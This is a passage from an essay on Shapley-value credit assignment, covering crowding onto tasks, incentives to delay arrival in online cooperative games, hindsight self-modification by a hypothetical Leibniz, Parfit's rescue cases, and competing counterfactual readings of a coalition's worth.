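The claim can also fail in the opposite direction. In Sempere's example, Alice and Bob can produce 15 together or 10 each separately. Suppose Bob could produce only 1 alone. The joint project is then better for the world, since 15 is more than 11, but Alice's share of it would be 7.5, so she prefers to work alone and get 10. She would have stayed in the joint project if she had been maximizing counterfactual value. Maximizing counterfactual value draws too many people into projects that need everyone, while maximizing Shapley value can draw too many into projects that need only one person and drive people away from projects that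 need several.

Engineers have studied how bad the crowding can get because they sometimes want machines to divide up tasks without a central controller. *Distributed Welfare Games* (Marden and Wierman, 2013) describes the approach, which is to give each agent a utility function, let it pursue its own utility, and choose the functions so that the resulting game has good properties. The agents might be sensors that have to cover an area or vehicles that have to hit a set of targets. One option is to make an agent's utility equal to its Shapley value among the agents that chose the same task.

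In *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation*, Marden and Roughgarden analysed the case in which each agent picks one task and a task's value depends only on how many agents pick it, with diminishing returns. The agents at a task are interchangeable, so the Shapley value gives them equal shares. A pure Nash equilibrium always exists, but the best allocation may not be an equilibrium.

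For example, suppose ten agents can choose among one task worth 100 and nine tasks worth 9 each, and any task needs only one agent. If all ten choose the big task, each gets 10, and none of them wants to leave for a task worth 9. Together they achieve 100, but they would achieve 181 if each took a different task.

This is close to the worst possible result. When all the agents have the same options, Marden and Roughgarden proved that the best total is at most

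1 + max ( W(k)/W(m) − k/m )

times the total in any pure Nash equilibrium. Here W(k) is the value of a task with k agents, and the maximum is over all tasks and all k ≤ m up to the number of agents. For tasks that one agent can complete, W is the same for any number of agents from one upwards, and the maximum is at k = 1 and m = 10. The bound is then 1.9, compared with a ratio of 1.81 in the example. With more agents it approaches 2. If four agents achieve twice as much as one, so that value grows with the square root of the number of agents, the bound is only 1.25. Crowding is worst where extra people are pure spares, and even there it destroys less than half of the achievable total, provided that joining a task costs nothing beyond giving up the alternatives.

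The crowding happens because shares must add up to what the group achieves. According to *Distributed control and game design* (2019), the Shapley value is the only rule in its class under which the agents' utilities always sum exactly to total welfare. Even when a task is full, its whole value is divided among the agents on it, so a newcomer can always get some of it.

Paying agents their counterfactual value removes this attraction and guarantees that the best allocation is an equilibrium. But there may also be bad equilibria, and Marden and Roughgarden give an example in which the Shapley value does better. Two agents choose among three tasks, and a task's value grows with the square root of the number of agents doing it. The first agent can do task A or task B, each worth 1 when one agent does it. The second agent can do task B or task C, and C is worth 0.414. The best allocation puts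 the first agent on A and the second on B, for a total of 2.

Suppose the first agent starts on B and the second on C, for a total of 1.414. Under counterfactual value, neither has a reason to move, because the first agent would get 1 on either of its tasks and the second would add 0.414 by joining B, the same as it gets on C. Under the Shapley value, the second agent would get half of 1.414, or 0.707, for joining B, so it moves. The first agent's share then falls from 1 to 0.707, so it leaves for A, and they reach the best total. Joining an occupied task helped here because the agent already there had an equally useful task to move to.

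Another remedy is to keep the shares but charge for crowding. In *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026), players invest in shared projects with diminishing returns, and each pays a fee equal to the amount by which their investment reduces the other players' payoffs. This restores the best overall allocation. It also returns to counterfactual value, because a player's share minus what the others lose is what the player adds to the total. The twentieth person in the queue for the job that needs no employer would take 5 from the others and pay a fee of 5, so they have no reason to join.

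### What the others would have done instead

One can still defend Sempere's claim without giving up the Shapley value. In the crowding calculations, each agent sticks to its chosen project even in coalitions where the other players are missing, so the donor who picks the neglected project achieves 1 alone. But if the other donor had not existed, this donor would presumably have funded the popular project and saved three lives. Sempere calculates DFID's value alone in this way, as the value of the nets it would have bought without AMF, even though it spent the money on something else.

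If we set the donor's worth alone at 3 whichever project the donor funds, choosing the neglected project gives a Shapley value of half of 3 plus half of 1, or 2. The popular project still gives 1.5015, so the donor now makes the right choice.

This works in general. If the worths of all smaller coalitions stay fixed, a player's choice affects only the worth of the whole group, which has a weight of 1/n in every player's share. Any choice that raises the total by 10 raises everyone's share by 10/n, so nobody can gain from a choice that lowers the total. The people in Sempere's joint-project examples are interchangeable and get equal shares under both readings, so those examples can't be used to tell the readings apart.

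Each smaller coalition of the ten agents is now worth the most that its members could achieve by spreading out. The agents still get 10 each if they all crowd onto the big task, but they get 18.1 each if they spread out, including the nine whose own tasks are worth only 9 each. Those nine receive credit as substitutes for the agent on the big task, but they no longer have to join the queue to get it. Anyone who left a useful task to join the queue would lose 0.9.

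This reading removes the reward for queueing by sharing the credit among everyone who would have stepped in. If a million people could have done a job worth 100, the person who did it gets 0.0001. Sempere's claim still has two weaknesses under this reading. First, people can get stuck. If twenty people working alone produce a total of 200, and a joint project worth 300 needs all of them, the first to switch lowers both the total and their own share. Second, anyone who bears a personal loss to create a benefit receives only a fraction of that benefit. When all ten agents are on the big task, the first to leave for a task worth 9 gains only 0.9, and would stay if moving meant a personal loss of 1.

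## Choosing when to arrive

Everyone in the queue for a job gets the same Shapley value, whether they joined first or last. In everyday life, though, people often give credit in the order things happened, and then someone can gain by choosing when to arrive.

*Shapley values* returns to Alice and Bob and their joint project worth 15 units. Alice thinks Bob is a sucker and waits until he has donated. His donation would achieve nothing without hers, so she claims all 15 units. She considers only what would happen without her, and takes Bob's donation as given. Sempere notes that this isn't exactly counterfactual value, which is 15 for each of them no matter who gave first.

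Her claim does follow from a rule we can call payment on arrival, which gives each person their marginal contribution at the moment they actually arrive. The shares under this rule always add up to what the whole group achieves. But whoever donates first gets 0 and whoever donates second gets 15, so Bob has the same reason to wait as Alice. If they both wait, the project gets no money.

The Shapley value averages payment on arrival over both orders, so Alice gets 7.5 whether she actually donates first or second. Her timing can affect her share only if it changes the worths. If her delay makes the project less useful, so that the two donations achieve 12 instead of 15, her share and Bob's both fall to 6.

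Sempere gives a more realistic case. An Indian state with 10 million inhabitants spends $60 million on vaccination and reaches 30% of them. A charity sends out reminders, which raise the rate to 35%, but reminders are useless if there is nowhere to get vaccinated. In vaccinated people, the shares are:

| | Government | Charity |
|---|---|---|
| Payment on arrival, government first | 3 million | 0.5 million |
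| Payment on arrival, charity first | 3.5 million | 0 |
| Shapley value | 3.25 million | 0.25 million |

Payment on arrival gives the extra half a million people to whichever of the two arrives last, while the Shapley value always splits them equally.

Payment on arrival sometimes rewards arriving early. Newton and Leibniz could each invent calculus alone, so the rule would give 100 to whoever did it first and nothing to the other, and they would have reason to race. *Incentives for Early Arrival in Cooperative Games* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that payment on arrival never rewards waiting if and only if the game is submodular, which means that what a player adds to a group never grows as the group gets larger. The proof compares arriving just before another player with arriving just after. Only that player's presence differs, so waiting helps only if it increases what you add.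 Waiting can therefore help donors who need each other, or an employer and an applicant, but not inventors who duplicate each other's work.

### Dividing the value before everyone has arrived

Alice's tactic fails under the Shapley value because the shares are calculated only once, at the end, when all the worths are known. Ge and colleagues point out that waiting until the end isn't always practical. A startup may have to divide what it has earned before all its investors have joined, and the founders may not know whether everyone has joined. Meanwhile, a fund can choose the best time to invest.

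Their model, an online cooperative game, is an ordinary cooperative game together with an order in which the players arrive. Worths are never negative, and they never fall when someone joins. After each arrival, the players present must divide everything they can achieve so far, and the division is final. Whoever makes it knows what each coalition of the players present could achieve, but not who is still to come or what they would add. Ge and colleagues make three demands of such a division:

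- No clawbacks: a player's share never falls when someone else arrives.
- No reward for waiting: a player never gets more by arriving later, if the others arrive in the same order as before.
- Shapley-fairness: a player's share, averaged over all orders of arrival, equals the player's Shapley value.

Simple rules can satisfy any two of these.

| Rule | No clawbacks | No reward for waiting | Shapley-fairness |
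|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to the first arrival | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payment on arrival | Yes | Only in submodular games | Yes |
| Recalculate the Shapley values after each arrival | Not always | Yes | Yes |

Giving everything to the first arrival is unfair because that player may be a null player. Recalculating the Shapley values after each arrival can require people to return money. In the hiring game, the first applicant would have to return 33.33 of their 50 when a second applicant arrived.

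In an example from Ge and colleagues, the repayment is temporary. Player A can achieve 3 alone and B can achieve 2, but they achieve only 4 together, so A's share falls from 3 to 2.5 when B arrives. It rises back to 3 when C arrives.

Clawbacks are a serious problem for wages or company shares, which people may already have spent or sold. They matter less for praise, because a historian can lower an estimate of someone's contribution without asking for anything back.

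In Alice and Bob's case, a rule can meet all three demands by giving all 15 units to whoever donated first, as soon as the other donation arrives. If Bob goes first, he gets nothing at first, because one donation alone achieves nothing, and then gets 15 when Alice donates. Alice would have received the 15 if she had gone first, so she can only lose by waiting. Each gets 7.5 on average over the two possible orders.

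### The first critical player

Ge and colleagues extended this rule to all games in which a coalition either succeeds or fails. They set the worth of success at 1, but here it is 100 to match the hiring game. In any order of arrival, one player's arrival turns failure into success. A player present at that moment is critical if the group would fail without them. The player who has just arrived is always critical, and some who came earlier may be too. The mechanism gives the entire 100 to the critical player who arrived first.

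The mechanism pays out only once, at the moment of success, so there are no clawbacks. It is also Shapley-fair. Take any order and swap the first critical player with the player whose arrival brought success. The same people are still present at the moment of success, and the same people are critical. The player whom the mechanism rewards in the original order therefore gets the 100 under payment on arrival in the swapped order. Swapping the two again restores the original order, so the swap matches the orders one to one, and each player wins equally often under the two rules. Payment on arrival averages out to the Shapley value, so the mechanism does too.

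The mechanism discourages waiting in many, but not all, of the games where payment on arrival rewards it. *Fair Incentives for Early Arrival in 0-1 Cooperative Games* (Ge, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) gives an exception with three players, in which a coalition succeeds if it contains A and at least one of B and C. This is the hiring game with A as the employer and B and C as the applicants. The Shapley values are 66.67 for A and 16.67 each for B and C.

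| Order of arrival | Success comes with | Critical players | Payment on arrival goes to | First critical player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | A, B | B | A |
| A, C, B | C | A, C | C | A |
| B, A, C | A | A, B | A | B |
| B, C, A | A | A | A | A |
| C, A, B | A | A, C | A | C |
| C, B, A | A | A | A | A |

Under both rules, A gets 100 in four of the six orders, while B and C get 100 in one order each, so each player's average is its Shapley value. Under payment on arrival, A gets nothing when it arrives first. The mechanism corrects this by giving A the full 100 in the first two orders.

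But A gains by waiting if the order is B, A, C. When A arrives, A and B succeed together and both are critical. B came first, so B gets 100 and A gets nothing. If A lets C go ahead, the order becomes B, C, A. When A arrives, the group would still succeed if either B or C left, so neither is critical. A is the only critical player and gets 100.

The same three people have achieved the same 100, but A's delay has moved all of it from B to A. The employer has profited by waiting for a line to form. Neither applicant, B or C, ever gains by arriving later in any of the table's other positions.

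An employer who could always arrive after both applicants would get 100 every time, and the applicants would get nothing. These amounts are the players' counterfactual values. So the mechanism can pay counterfactual values when the employer chooses when to arrive, even though it averages out to the Shapley value when the order of arrival is random.

### Why no mechanism can fix this

Ge and colleagues proved that no mechanism can stop the employer from waiting and also meet the other two demands.

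Suppose there are three players, and A and B arrive first. They succeed, so they must divide the whole 100 at once. C's arrival can't change their shares, because C adds nothing and clawbacks aren't allowed. But C might never come, and then A and B would be the whole group, each with a Shapley value of 50. A's share must therefore average 50 over the orders A, B and B, A. The same is true if A and C arrive first, so A gets 50 on average over the four orders in which A isn't last.

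A's Shapley value with all three players is 66.67, so A's payoffs over the six arrival orders add up to 400. A gets only 200 in total from the four orders in which A isn't last, so A must get the full 100 in each of the two orders in which A is last. Since the employer, A, gets everything by arriving last and only 50 on average by arriving earlier, there is at least one order in which A would do better to wait.

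The proof depends on uncertainty about whether C will come. If everyone knew from the start that all three players would arrive, they could meet all three demands by giving A 66.67 in every order. If only one applicant were there at the moment of success, that applicant would get the remaining 33.33. If both were there, they would get 16.67 each. A's share would then be the same whenever A arrived, and an applicant would never do better by coming later.

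When the future is uncertain, the mechanism can't give A credit for a choice of applicants until the second applicant arrives. By then it may already have paid the first applicant, so A can be sure of that credit only by waiting until both applicants are there.

Ge and colleagues also found that a game of success and failure has this problem exactly when some player achieves nothing alone but is the only indispensable member of some successful coalition. No mechanism meets all three demands in such a game, but rewarding the first critical player meets them in all the others. Ignoring players' names, there are eight three-player games of success and failure in which some coalition succeeds, and only the hiring game with two applicants has the problem.

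With a single applicant, the hiring game is the same as the game between Alice and Bob, and the employer gains nothing by waiting. In every hiring game with two or more applicants, the employer can profit by waiting, because the applicants can replace each other and the employer is the only person a group with two applicants can't do without.

### When success comes in degrees

Many projects have more than two possible outcomes. Ge and colleagues split such a game into success-or-failure games, each with a positive weight, and reward the first critical player in each. They can do this as players arrive, without knowing who is still to come. The rule stays Shapley-fair and free of clawbacks in every game where the worth never falls as people join. If players can't gain by waiting in any of the smaller games, they can't gain by waiting in the original game either.

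However, splitting the game can create a new problem. Suppose A and B could each make the same invention, C alone could make another, and each invention is worth 1. Payment on arrival works perfectly here, since C always gets 1 and the other unit goes to A or B, whichever comes first. Ge and colleagues' method instead splits the game into two successes, having at least one invention and having both. The second success requires C but only one of A and B, so C is in the same position as the employer.

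If the order is A, C, B, the method gives A both units. A gets one for being the first to arrive and the other for being the first critical player when C completes the pair. C gets nothing for an invention that nobody else could have made. If C waits until B has arrived, C becomes the only critical player for the second success and gets one unit.

Splitting the game into one game for each invention would avoid this, but it would require information about players who haven't arrived yet. In *Incentives for Early Arrival in Cooperative Games (Extended Abstract)*, Ge, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) list as an open problem which games of this more general kind have a mechanism that meets all three demands.

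### Sharing costs

The impossibility result applies to dividing benefits. Ge, Zhang and Zhao report that when people divide costs instead, a single mechanism satisfies the corresponding requirements in all cost-sharing games, meaning those in which an extra participant never reduces the total cost.

A version of the three-player game suggests why costs are easier than benefits. Suppose A speaks only French, while B and C speak only English. A meeting between A and either of the others needs an interpreter, who costs 100. The Shapley value again assigns 66.67 to A and 16.67 each to B and C, but now these are the amounts they pay.

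The natural equivalent of a ban on clawbacks is a rule that nobody's bill can rise after they join, though refunds are allowed. Suppose, then, that the person whose arrival makes the interpreter necessary pays the 100. If A arrives first, B second and C third, B pays on arrival and C later refunds B the full 100. If C arrives second and B third, C pays and B refunds C.

- A pays 100 in the four orders in which A isn't first.
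- B pays 100 only in the order A, C, B.
- C pays 100 only in the order A, B, C.

The averages are the Shapley values, and nobody can save money by arriving later. A pays nothing when arriving first and 100 otherwise. B and C each pay only when arriving last, after A and the other English speaker.

The refund lets a latecomer who adds nothing to the cost take over part of somebody else's bill. When the players are dividing a benefit, a latecomer who adds nothing can't change anyone's share, because there is no new value to hand out and the earlier arrivals can't give any back.

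### Giving up Shapley-fairness

Another response, taken by Aziz, Guo and Sun (2025) in *Participation Incentives in Online Cooperative Games*, is to drop the link to the Shapley value and look instead at whether people have reason to take part at all. Rewarding the first critical player can leave someone with nothing even when the group needed them to succeed, as happens to Alice if she donates after Bob. Aziz and colleagues formalise several incentives to participate, show that existing mechanisms fail to provide them, and propose new mechanisms that do. The new mechanisms also reward early arrival, whatever each coalition is worth.

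Rewarding early arrival is easy without Shapley-fairness. For instance, we could divide every increase in worth equally among everyone present, including the newcomer who caused it. In the hiring game, A would get 50 by arriving first or second and 33.33 by arriving last, so A would gain nothing by waiting. The same is true for every player in any game where worths never fall as people join, because a player who comes earlier shares in at least as much of the increase, and never with more people.

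One drawback is that A's average share would fall from 66.67 to 44.44, while each applicant's would rise from 16.67 to 27.78. A worse problem is that someone who can't contribute anything would get a share of every increase after they arrived. If a bystander arrived first and Alice and Bob then donated, the bystander would get 5 of the 15 units. This way of stopping the employer from waiting would therefore reward people just for standing in line, which the null player condition rules out.

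### Sharing among the critical players

One can also keep Shapley-fairness but make the division less extreme. Ge, Zhang and Zhao worried that an important player may get nothing in the actual order of arrival, even if the average over all orders is fair. They wanted to divide the value among all the critical players instead of giving everything to the first of them to arrive.

An equal split among the critical players would again reward waiting. Suppose a project worth 100 needs A, B and at least one of C and D. If they arrive in the order C, A, B, D, the project succeeds when B arrives, and C, A and B are all critical, so each gets 33.33. But if B lets D go ahead, C is no longer critical when B arrives, so B shares the 100 only with A and gets 50.

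The mechanism they propose, Egalitarian Value-Sharing, removes this gain. It gives the player who completes the project the share they would have had without the delay. To find this share, it moves the player earlier in the order as long as their arrival would still complete the project. In the order C, A, D, B, it can move B ahead of D, so B gets only 33.33. The other 66.67 goes to A, the only other critical player. B's delay now shifts 33.33 from C to A and gains B nothing.

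This mechanism meets all three demands wherever they are compatible. Ge, Zhang and Zhao compared it with the other mechanisms that do so and that never favour the later of two interchangeable players. None of them gives the worst-off critical player a higher share in any order. Among those whose shares also don't depend on the players' names, none comes closer to the Shapley values on average, measured by squared distance.

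The mechanism still rewards delay when an employer, A, has two applicants, B and C. If they arrive in the order B, A, C, then A and B get 50 each. If A waits until both applicants are there, A is the only critical player and gets the full 100, because the mechanism has nobody else to give the remainder to. The gain from waiting is smaller than before, from 50 to 100 instead of from 0 to 100, but it can be enough to make A delay useful work.

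Suppose A could hire B and start work today. If A holds the job open for a month to see whether C applies, the work will be worth 90 instead of 100. A will get all 90 if C applies and 45 otherwise, compared with 50 for starting today. A therefore gains on average by waiting if the chance that C will apply is more than one in nine, even though the group loses 10 either way.

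## Self-modifying after seeing that the work matters

Someone who waits can see what others have achieved before deciding what to do. An employer can use this to arrive last. An onlooker could go further by finding out which work turned out to be valuable and then becoming the sort of person who would have done it.

The commenter on the forum argued that this earns nothing, because the onlooker would not have made the change in the worlds where the group needed him. Rice asked for an example. Suppose Leibniz knows little mathematics and has no plans to learn more. Newton invents calculus, and Leibniz sees how much it is worth. He then trains for five years, without looking at Newton's papers, until he could and would have invented calculus himself if nobody else had. He isn't pretending, and he would pass a fair test. The argument that he still gets no credit has six steps:

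1. Leibniz's share is half of what he adds alone plus half of what he adds to Newton.
2. He adds nothing to Newton, who has already invented calculus.
3. His share is therefore half of v(Leibniz), the worth of a world with Leibniz and without Newton.
4. In that world there was no success for Leibniz to see.
5. Without seeing it, he would not have trained.
6. Without the training, he would not have invented calculus.

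So v(Leibniz) is 0, Leibniz gets 0 and Newton gets 100. The worths are the same as for the envious Leibniz in the *Shapley Value Calculator*, although this Leibniz is telling the truth about his abilities. He acquires them only once Newton has succeeded, when nobody has any use for them.

The first three steps are arithmetic, but the others are claims about what would have happened, and any of those could be false in a particular case.

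### The chance that he would have done it anyway

Perhaps Leibniz would have taken up mathematics even without Newton's example. Let p be the probability that he would have invented calculus in Newton's absence. The expected worth v(Leibniz) is then 100p, so his share is 50p and Newton's is 100 − 50p.

Leibniz gets this 50p whether or not he trains after seeing Newton succeed. His training can't change p, because p applies to a world without that success. So the argument proves only that people gain nothing by changing themselves in hindsight, and they may still deserve what they already had.

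p can be below 1 for several reasons. Leibniz would have had to notice that the problem was worth solving and then solve it. If he had a 0.4 chance of noticing and a 0.5 chance of then solving it, p is 0.2 and he gets 10. A delay can also reduce his share. Suppose he would certainly have invented calculus, but twenty years later, and the delay would have cut its worth from 100 to 60. His share is then 30 and Newton's is 70.

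*Shapley values* applies the same idea to the Iodine Global Network, a charity that promotes iodised salt. The charity gets half the credit for its work if another organisation would have taken its place, and three quarters if there was only an even chance of that. A rival that learns how to iodise salt by watching the charity doesn't lower the charity's share.

### The third rescue mission

The same reasoning works with more people. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft. If four people stand on a platform, their weight will raise a lift and save all the miners. In the version called the Third Rescue Mission, five people stand on it. None of the five makes any difference given what the others do, yet together they save a hundred lives.

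Parfit had proposed that the people who together benefit others are the smallest group of whom it is true that, had they all acted differently, the others would not have benefited. This excludes irrelevant bystanders (Parfit's example is Fred Astaire), but it doesn't single out one group here. The miners would have died if any two of the five rescuers had stayed away, so ten different pairs fit the definition. In a later draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit withdrew the claim that we ever need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. That withdrawal concerns what each rescuer ought to do and doesn't settle how to divide the credit.

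In *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020), if all five people see the opportunity at the same time, each gets a fifth of the credit, or 20 lives. If four people see it and a fifth joins after seeing them, the first four get 25 lives each and the fifth gets 0.

In the first case, any four of the five would have saved the miners. A rescuer adds 100 lives by entering fourth, which happens in one-fifth of the possible orders. In the second case, if the latecomer joins only when she sees four people on the platform, removing one of the first four keeps her away too, and the miners die. She adds nothing to any coalition, so she is a null player. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) proves that adding a null player leaves everyone else's share unchanged, so the first four keep their 25 each.

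But Sempere doesn't discuss what happens if she would also have joined three people. Any four of the five would then have saved the miners, just as when they all came independently, so each of the five gets 20. The actual events are still the same, since four people stood on the platform, a fifth joined them, and the miners lived.

If she would have joined three people with probability p, she gets 20p and each of the others gets 25 − 5p. In general, if a job worth 100 takes k people, and one more person would have replaced any missing worker with probability p, that person's share is 100p/(k + 1). This gives Leibniz's 50p when k is 1.

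It would be odd for p to be 0, because someone willing to climb onto a platform that already has enough people would usually be willing to climb onto one that is a person short. But p could be 0 if the lift starts to move when the fourth person steps on and she notices it only because it moves. It could also be 0 if three people would have given up and gone home before she came past. In that case her share is 0 because of what the others would have done, even if she was willing to help.

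Sempere's figures for another of Parfit's cases do give credit to a rescuer who stays at home. In the First Rescue Mission, Dan is one of four people on the platform, but he could instead save ten people elsewhere, and a fifth rescuer would then take his place. Sempere assigns a worth of 100 to every group of four and 10 to every smaller group that includes Dan. If Dan stays on the platform, his share is 26 lives and everyone else's is 18.5, including the fifth rescuer's. If he goes elsewhere, the five save 110 people and his share rises to 28, so he has a reason to go.

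The latecomer can't become this kind of substitute in hindsight. Suppose she sees four people on the platform and resolves that from now on she would also join a group of three. If she had seen only three, she would not have made that resolution, because seeing four prompted it. She gets credit only if seeing three would also have led her to help.

Parfit's phrase "given what the others do" obscures this difference. It keeps the latecomer on the platform when we imagine that one of the earlier rescuers is absent, so she looks like a substitute even if she would not have come in that case. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), which uses the Shapley value to explain a model's predictions, separates the direct effect of changing one input while the others stay the same from the indirect effect that comes from the resulting changes in the others. The forum argument depends on counting Leibniz's response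 to Newton's absence.

### If somebody else brought the news

Now suppose that Leibniz trained because a third person, R, told him how valuable calculus would be. If Newton had never existed, R would have said the same and Leibniz would have reacted the same way. Step 4 of the argument then fails, because Leibniz would have had a reason to train even without Newton.

Every coalition that includes Newton is worth 100. Leibniz and R together are also worth 100, but each alone is worth 0. Newton adds 100 unless he enters last, so his share is 66.67. Leibniz adds 100 only in the order R, Leibniz, Newton, and R adds 100 only in the order Leibniz, R, Newton, so each of them gets 16.67.

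If Leibniz had been someone who ignored R, he and R would have received 0 and Newton would have received 100. His willingness to respond therefore moves 33.33 away from Newton, although no more calculus is produced. This is gaming, and it works because R sends the same message with or without Newton. It would not work if Leibniz had trained only after both hearing from R and seeing Newton succeed. If R would have spoken only half the time in Newton's absence, Leibniz and R would get 8.33 each.

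The result also depends on whether R counts as a player. If R is part of the background, Leibniz alone is worth 100 and gets 50. *Shapley Values II* raises the same problem with a puzzle in which Phil sees 30 puppies drowning and shouts to Emma, who saves them all while he watches. If neither would have saved any puppies without the other, they get 15 each. In a related puzzle, Emma notices the puppies because a rock splashes into the pond, and she gets all 30 because a rock isn't a player. Similarly, an onlooker who learned what was valuable from a book or a rumour would keep more credit than one who learned it from a named colleague.

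### Being ready beforehand

Leibniz can also avoid the argument by modifying himself before he hears anything about calculus. Suppose he adopts a general policy of finding important gaps in mathematics and filling any that nobody else is working on. If the policy is completely reliable, it would have led him to calculus in Newton's absence. Then p is 1 and he gets 50, even though Newton invented calculus and Leibniz did nothing.

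The policy has to respond to the gap, though. Leibniz earns nothing from a policy of mastering whatever great mathematicians have just invented, however early he adopts it, because without Newton there would have been no calculus to master. Likewise, the latecomer at the platform earns nothing from a lifelong habit of joining groups of four.

Whether an early change counts as gaming depends on the chance, at the time, that somebody will later need it.

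### When to remove Newton

The argument assumes that the evaluator imagines a history in which Newton was already absent before he would have succeeded. If the evaluator instead imagines Newton dropping out today, Leibniz has already trained, so v(Leibniz) is 100. Each man then gets 50, and Leibniz has gained by modifying himself.

The mistake is to delete calculus but keep its effect on Leibniz. If the evaluator removed Newton today and deleted nothing else, the world would still have calculus without either man, so neither would seem to add anything. Deleting both calculus and its effects gives Leibniz a Shapley value of 0.

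In this case, the evaluator can remove Newton from birth or from any later date before his success first affected Leibniz, and the answer is the same. In other cases an earlier date can change the result. Suppose a letter from the young Newton had inspired Leibniz to study mathematics, and Leibniz would then have invented calculus without further help. If the evaluator removes Newton just after the letter, Leibniz could still invent calculus, and the two get 50 each. If the evaluator removes Newton from birth, Leibniz never becomes a mathematician, and Newton gets 100. With the earlier date, Newton also gets credit for inspiring a possible replacement, which the evaluator may or may not want to measure.

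If the calculation went back far enough, everybody's ancestors would get a share. Ozzie Gooen makes this point in a puzzle that Sempere reprints. Emma sees 50 puppies drowning and has time to save only 30. She calls Phil over and together they save all 50. Gooen jokes that Emma and Phil each deserve an infinitesimal fraction of the credit, because their parents were necessary too. He then counts only value from the moment the story begins, which gives Emma credit for 40 puppies and Phil credit for 10.

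Those numbers require Phil alone to be worth 0, since he would not have noticed the puppies without Emma. If the evaluator instead removes Emma just after her shout, and Phil could also save 30 puppies alone, then Phil alone is worth 30 and they get 25 each. Removing Emma a few seconds later shifts credit for 15 puppies from her to Phil.

A later date can still be better for deciding what to do. Sempere quotes an objection by the philosopher Toby Ord about Alice and Bob's joint project. If Bob has already paid his $1,000, Alice can finish that project and create 15 units or fund a separate one worth 10. If she compares her 7.5-unit share with the 10 units, she will choose the separate project and leave the world worse off. Ord suggests treating people who have already committed as part of the environment. Alice is then the only player, so she compares the full 15 units with 10.

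Sempere replies that this gives people a reason to commit first. A donor who makes a binding promise to a favourite charity could draw Ord's money towards it and away from better ones. Alice can use Ord's suggestion to decide where her money will now do the most good, but not to decide how much credit Bob deserves or whether she should have a policy of rewarding people who move first.

### Three readings of worth

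The dispute over Leibniz arises because "what a coalition would achieve" can mean what its members could have done, what they would have done, or what they can do now. The table below assumes that Leibniz could have trained himself without Newton, and would have done so with probability p.

| v(Leibniz) means what Leibniz ... | Share before training | Share after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
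| could have achieved without Newton | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| would have achieved without Newton | 50p | 50p | 0 |
| can achieve now without Newton | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The forum argument's conclusion that Leibniz gets 0 depends on the "would have" reading. But training in hindsight would not raise his Shapley value under the "could have" reading either. If Leibniz could have trained himself, he could have invented calculus, so he already gets 50 without training. If he could not have trained without Newton, he gets 0 whether or not he trains afterward. Training in hindsight raises his value only under the "can do now" reading.

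Shapley's axioms don't determine which reading to use. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) compares two ways of explaining a model's predictions. They calculate the worths differently, but both use the same Shapley formula and satisfy all four axioms.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the "could have" reading to assign blame. They consider a hundred fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so he believes his own choice hardly matters. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore measure how much each group could have reduced the risk by coordinating, with a discount for the cost, and divide the blame using the Shapley value. They ask whether the fishermen could feasibly have coordinated, but not whether the fishermen would have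 wanted to.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two self-driving cars that crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Mu and Najib calculate a coalition's worth by keeping its members' actual choices and assuming that everyone else does whatever makes a crash least likely. The first car's share of responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24. If the second car had brakes as good as the first's, its share would double to 0.48, even though it still didn't brake.

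This reading can punish a person for responding sensibly to what she sees. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) bases blame on how much each group could have improved the result if everyone else had behaved as they did. It shows that, under the Shapley value, an agent who improves the result can receive more blame.

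For example, suppose Ann and Ben can produce 10 together, but Ben does nothing. If Ann keeps working on the joint project, they produce 0. Ann could have raised this to 1 by doing a small job alone, and Ben could have raised it to 10 by helping, so her blame is 0.5 and his is 9.5. If Ann sees that Ben is idle and switches to the small job, they produce 1. Neither could now improve on this alone, so they split the blame for the missing 9 equally. Ann's blame rises from 0.5 to 4.5 because she switched to the most productive option she had while Ben was idle.

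*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an exact version of the "would have" reading for an artificial agent that learns from rewards. The players are the agent's successive actions. To find how much an action contributed, Li and colleagues replay the episode with some actions replaced. The agent repeats its original action wherever it is in the same situation as before. Otherwise, they draw a new action from its policy, which sets the probability of each action in each situation.

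Under this rule, we can't carry over Leibniz's decision to train, because deleting calculus changes his situation. We have to draw a new decision from the Leibniz of that time, and p is the chance that it leads to calculus.

Li and colleagues also have to choose whether to replace an action with a random one, one from a fixed reference policy, or what the agent would typically do. This choice can change how much credit is available. If Newton would have invented calculus in nine replays out of ten, then replacing him with his typical self leaves credit for only 10 of the 100, while removing him altogether leaves credit for all 100.

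### What the evaluator has to know

Leibniz can game only the "can do now" reading, which is also the easiest to apply because the evaluator just has to test him. For the "could have" reading, the evaluator needs to know what abilities and opportunities Leibniz had earlier. For the "would have" reading, the evaluator also needs to know what prompted him to train and how he would have behaved without that prompt.

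Patent examiners answer a similar question when they decide whether an invention was obvious. Under the "could-would approach" in *Chapter VII* of the European Patent Office's guidelines, an invention is obvious only if, before the date of the patent claim, a skilled person had a reason, and not just the ability, to reach it from what was already known. The office's appeal boards have asked for tangible evidence of that reason. They have also warned that, once an invention exists, it is often easy to show that somebody could have made it by combining older ideas.

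A historian could look for the same kind of evidence about Leibniz, such as notes written before he heard of Newton's work that show him pursuing the problem. The historian would have to read them carefully, because anyone who knows calculus could find hints of it in Leibniz's early notes. The EPO's *Ex post facto analysis* warns against interpreting older documents in the light of a problem that they never mention. The comparison with patents is limited, because examiners imagine a standard skilled person, while p depends on Leibniz himself.

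Training in hindsight can still raise Leibniz's credit if the historian doesn't know why he trained. Suppose the historian knows that Leibniz has the right skills, and that three quarters of people with those skills would have had them without Newton. The historian sets p at 0.75 and gives Leibniz 37.5. A Leibniz who trained only because of Newton gains 37.5, while one who would have trained anyway loses 12.5.

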